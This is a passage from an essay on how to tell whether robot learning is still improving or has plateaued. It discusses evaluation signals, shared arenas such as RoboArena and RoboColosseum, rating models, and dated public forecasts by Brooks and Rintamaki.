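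| Success in unseen places | Wider ability and a better fit to the test | Success in new homes rises | Only familiar homes improve |
| Results repeated by outsiders | Real gains and favourable testing | Others measure a similar gain | The gain shrinks or disappears |
| Failures per hour | A plateau in reliability and a score near its maximum | Failures halve at the same working speed | Failures stay level at that speed |
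| Human interventions | Autonomy and hidden labour | One person looks after more robots each year | The number stays the same |
| Speed relative to people | Faster work and success that depends on patience | From 8 times slower to 4, then 2 | From 8 times slower to 7, then 6.8 |
| Paid deployment | Useful work and laboratory gains | Customers renew and expand | Pilots end or stay small |

The first sign is listed first because a laboratory can check it without waiting a year. The laboratory can train the same model on an eighth, a quarter, half and all of its data, then test the four versions in the same week. The comparison needs at least three amounts of data because the two failure-rate series in the table first differ at the second doubling. The larger datasets should also cover more kitchens, because adding demonstrations from the same kitchens soon stops helping.

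Success in unseen places is valuable evidence because developers rarely show it. Rivière and Denain describe Physical Intelligence's π0.5 as an exception because, after learning from about 104 homes, it approached the performance of a model trained directly in the test homes. But developers can also do well on a test by collecting training data under very similar conditions. On SimplerEnv, a simulated benchmark meant to test policies trained on real robots, Jiang and colleagues trained a tiny model for each task on 120 demonstrations recorded in simulation, under conditions close to those of the official test. Together the tiny models succeeded in 91 of 96 attempts, while a far larger, broadly trained model had succeeded in 92.

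Outsiders who repeat a test can remove the developer's influence on it, but they may get a lower score because they set up the robot badly. Failing to reproduce the developer's score is therefore weaker evidence than reproducing it, unless the outsiders also reproduce an older model's score.

Failures per hour can fall because the robot does less. If a robot handles 60 items an hour and drops 2% of them, it fails 1.2 times an hour. If it slows to 30 items an hour, it fails 0.6 times, with no gain in skill. Arkhangelskiy found the same tradeoff in his data, where a longer time limit increased the average time between failures but reduced the number of items per hour.

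Human interventions matter because they add labor costs. If each robot needs three minutes of help every hour, one person can look after at most 20 robots. At three minutes every ten hours, the limit is 200. But companies seldom publish their intervention rates, and moving robots to easier work also lowers the rate, just as easier routes reduce disengagements in self-driving cars.

The best of Arkhangelskiy's four models took about seven times as long per item as a person controlling the same robot remotely. The gap would probably be larger against someone using their own hands. A slow robot can partly make up for its speed by working longer hours. At a fifth of a person's speed, a robot working 20 hours a day does as much as a person does in four hours.

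Paid deployment is the hardest sign of progress to fake, but it arrives late. DYNA's robots folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% met the quality standard. This is good evidence, but only about towel folding. According to Rivière and Denain, the tasks in commercial use are mostly simple ones that purpose-built systems already handle well, so rising sales may reflect cheaper machines or better sales staff rather than more capable general-purpose robots.

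### Can shared tests provide the series?

Many of these problems would shrink if independent people tested every important model on the same robots each year. RoboArena comes fairly close. Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *RoboArena*, describe a network of seven universities with the same type of robot arm. An evaluator chooses a scene and a task, runs two policies one after the other without knowing which they are, and restores the scene in between. The evaluator then gives each policy a progress score from 0 to 100 and says which was better. In the first study, 612 such comparisons ranked seven policies more accurately than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks. (The researchers took the correct order from 4,284 runs, in which every policy attempted every task.)

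A ranking alone doesn't show how fast robots are improving, but ratings can. In the simplest version, policy A beats policy B with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_A - \theta_B)}},$$

where $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are their ratings. If each year's best policy beats the previous year's in 75% of comparisons, the top rating rises by 1.1 a year.

Success could plateau even during such a steady rise. Atreya and colleagues found that evaluators regularly gave two policies the same progress score but still preferred one, for example because it moved more quickly or confidently. The average progress score, in contrast, may stay level while ability grows, since evaluators can choose harder tasks as robots improve. A good series would therefore keep one old policy in the pool for years and report how much further the newest policy gets on the same tasks.

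RoboArena had grown to 3,883 sessions and 10,783 runs by July 2026, according to Claru's *RoboArena Dataset Snapshot* (2026). But it depends on volunteer evaluators, who earn one comparison of their own policy for each comparison they run. This reward also gives them a reason to cheat. Pertsch (2026), in *Benchmark manipulation allegations on RoboArena*, said the organisers had seen some evidence of manipulation and had taken steps to protect the results. The leaderboard now marks policies with few comparisons.

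A newer project, *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), pays its evaluators. It reports 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites, such as homes, food courts and factories, from mid-September to late October 2026. That is about 11,400 runs in six weeks, more than RoboArena had accumulated by July. The project hired up to 30 full-time operators, so this one data point took as much as 180 person-weeks of work. Choosing the most informative pairs to compare can reduce that work, since it produced a nearly correct ranking after 400 to 500 comparisons instead of about 1,000.

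RoboColosseum's second track may be more useful for measuring growth. It has 20 fixed tasks, and each model learns from the same 100 demonstrations per task. The researchers are releasing these demonstrations, so someone could repeat the test in 2027 with both old and new models. The first results leave plenty of room for improvement, particularly on the humanoid, where no model completed any of the five tasks and average progress was between 13% and 23%. But the rankings on different robots agreed only weakly (0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1), so a plateau on one robot would be weak evidence of a plateau on the others.

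Few groups can afford tests on this scale. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* gives a first-hand account of running a contest for household robots. About 60 teams entered the simulated part, but the organisers briefly tested only three on a real robot, a model that cost $25,000. Simulated series such as RoboLab are cheaper, but they can also be interrupted, as when NVIDIA paused new submissions to RoboLab, a pause still in place while it revises the process.

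### Forecasts that someone can check

Public forecasts can also help separate the hypotheses, provided they have a date and a clear test. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) updates a list of dated forecasts he has kept since 2018. The table gives some of his open forecasts and one by the blogger Jacob Rintamaki. For each of his own forecasts, Brooks predicts that the event won't happen before the year listed.

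| Event | Forecaster | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation at human speed with 90% general reliability | Rintamaki | Possible by the end of 2026 |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest American cities | Brooks | Not before 2028 |
| A robot that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | Brooks | Not before 2028 |
| A robot in regular use that carries parcels from a vehicle to inside the front door | Brooks | Not before 2028 |
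| An expensive product that can get around almost any American home | Brooks | Not before 2030 |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | Brooks | Between 2030 and 2040 |

In *The One Nine Thesis*, Rintamaki calls his claim very provocative and admits that the available tests are primitive, so the claim may remain unsettled even after its deadline. The evidence so far is unfavourable to it. The best model Arkhangelskiy tested was about seven times too slow, and Nguyen and colleagues found that every system they tested struggled to complete varied tasks reliably. Neither study tested the companies' best private systems.

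Brooks's forecasts are clearer, but most of them can fail only if progress is fast. His 2027 parcel forecast would prove right under either a plateau or moderate growth. He also grades his own forecasts, sometimes early. In summer 2026 he declared his taxi forecast correct 18 months ahead of time, because he couldn't see Waymo growing fivefold in 2027. Waymo had 15 cities by September, so it now needs to grow only a little over threefold to prove him wrong. He will probably still be right, but his early verdict now looks less certain.

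The task definitions in Rivière and Denain's survey would make good forecasting questions. The furniture task requires a robot to assemble something comparable to a particular IKEA dressing table, taking at most four times as long as the average person, without having trained on that furniture model. In the computer task, the robot has to connect at least three types of cable inside the case, and the computer then has to start. Holson's challenge, which IEEE Spectrum published, has similarly concrete events.

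These definitions still need a deadline, and each hypothesis needs a probability of success by then. If the furniture task has a 60% chance of success by the end of 2028 under continued growth and a 10% chance under a plateau, success would favour growth by 6 to 1. Failure would favour a plateau by only 2.25 to 1 (90% against 40%), so equally strong evidence for a plateau would require several missed deadlines on tasks that don't all depend on the same skill.
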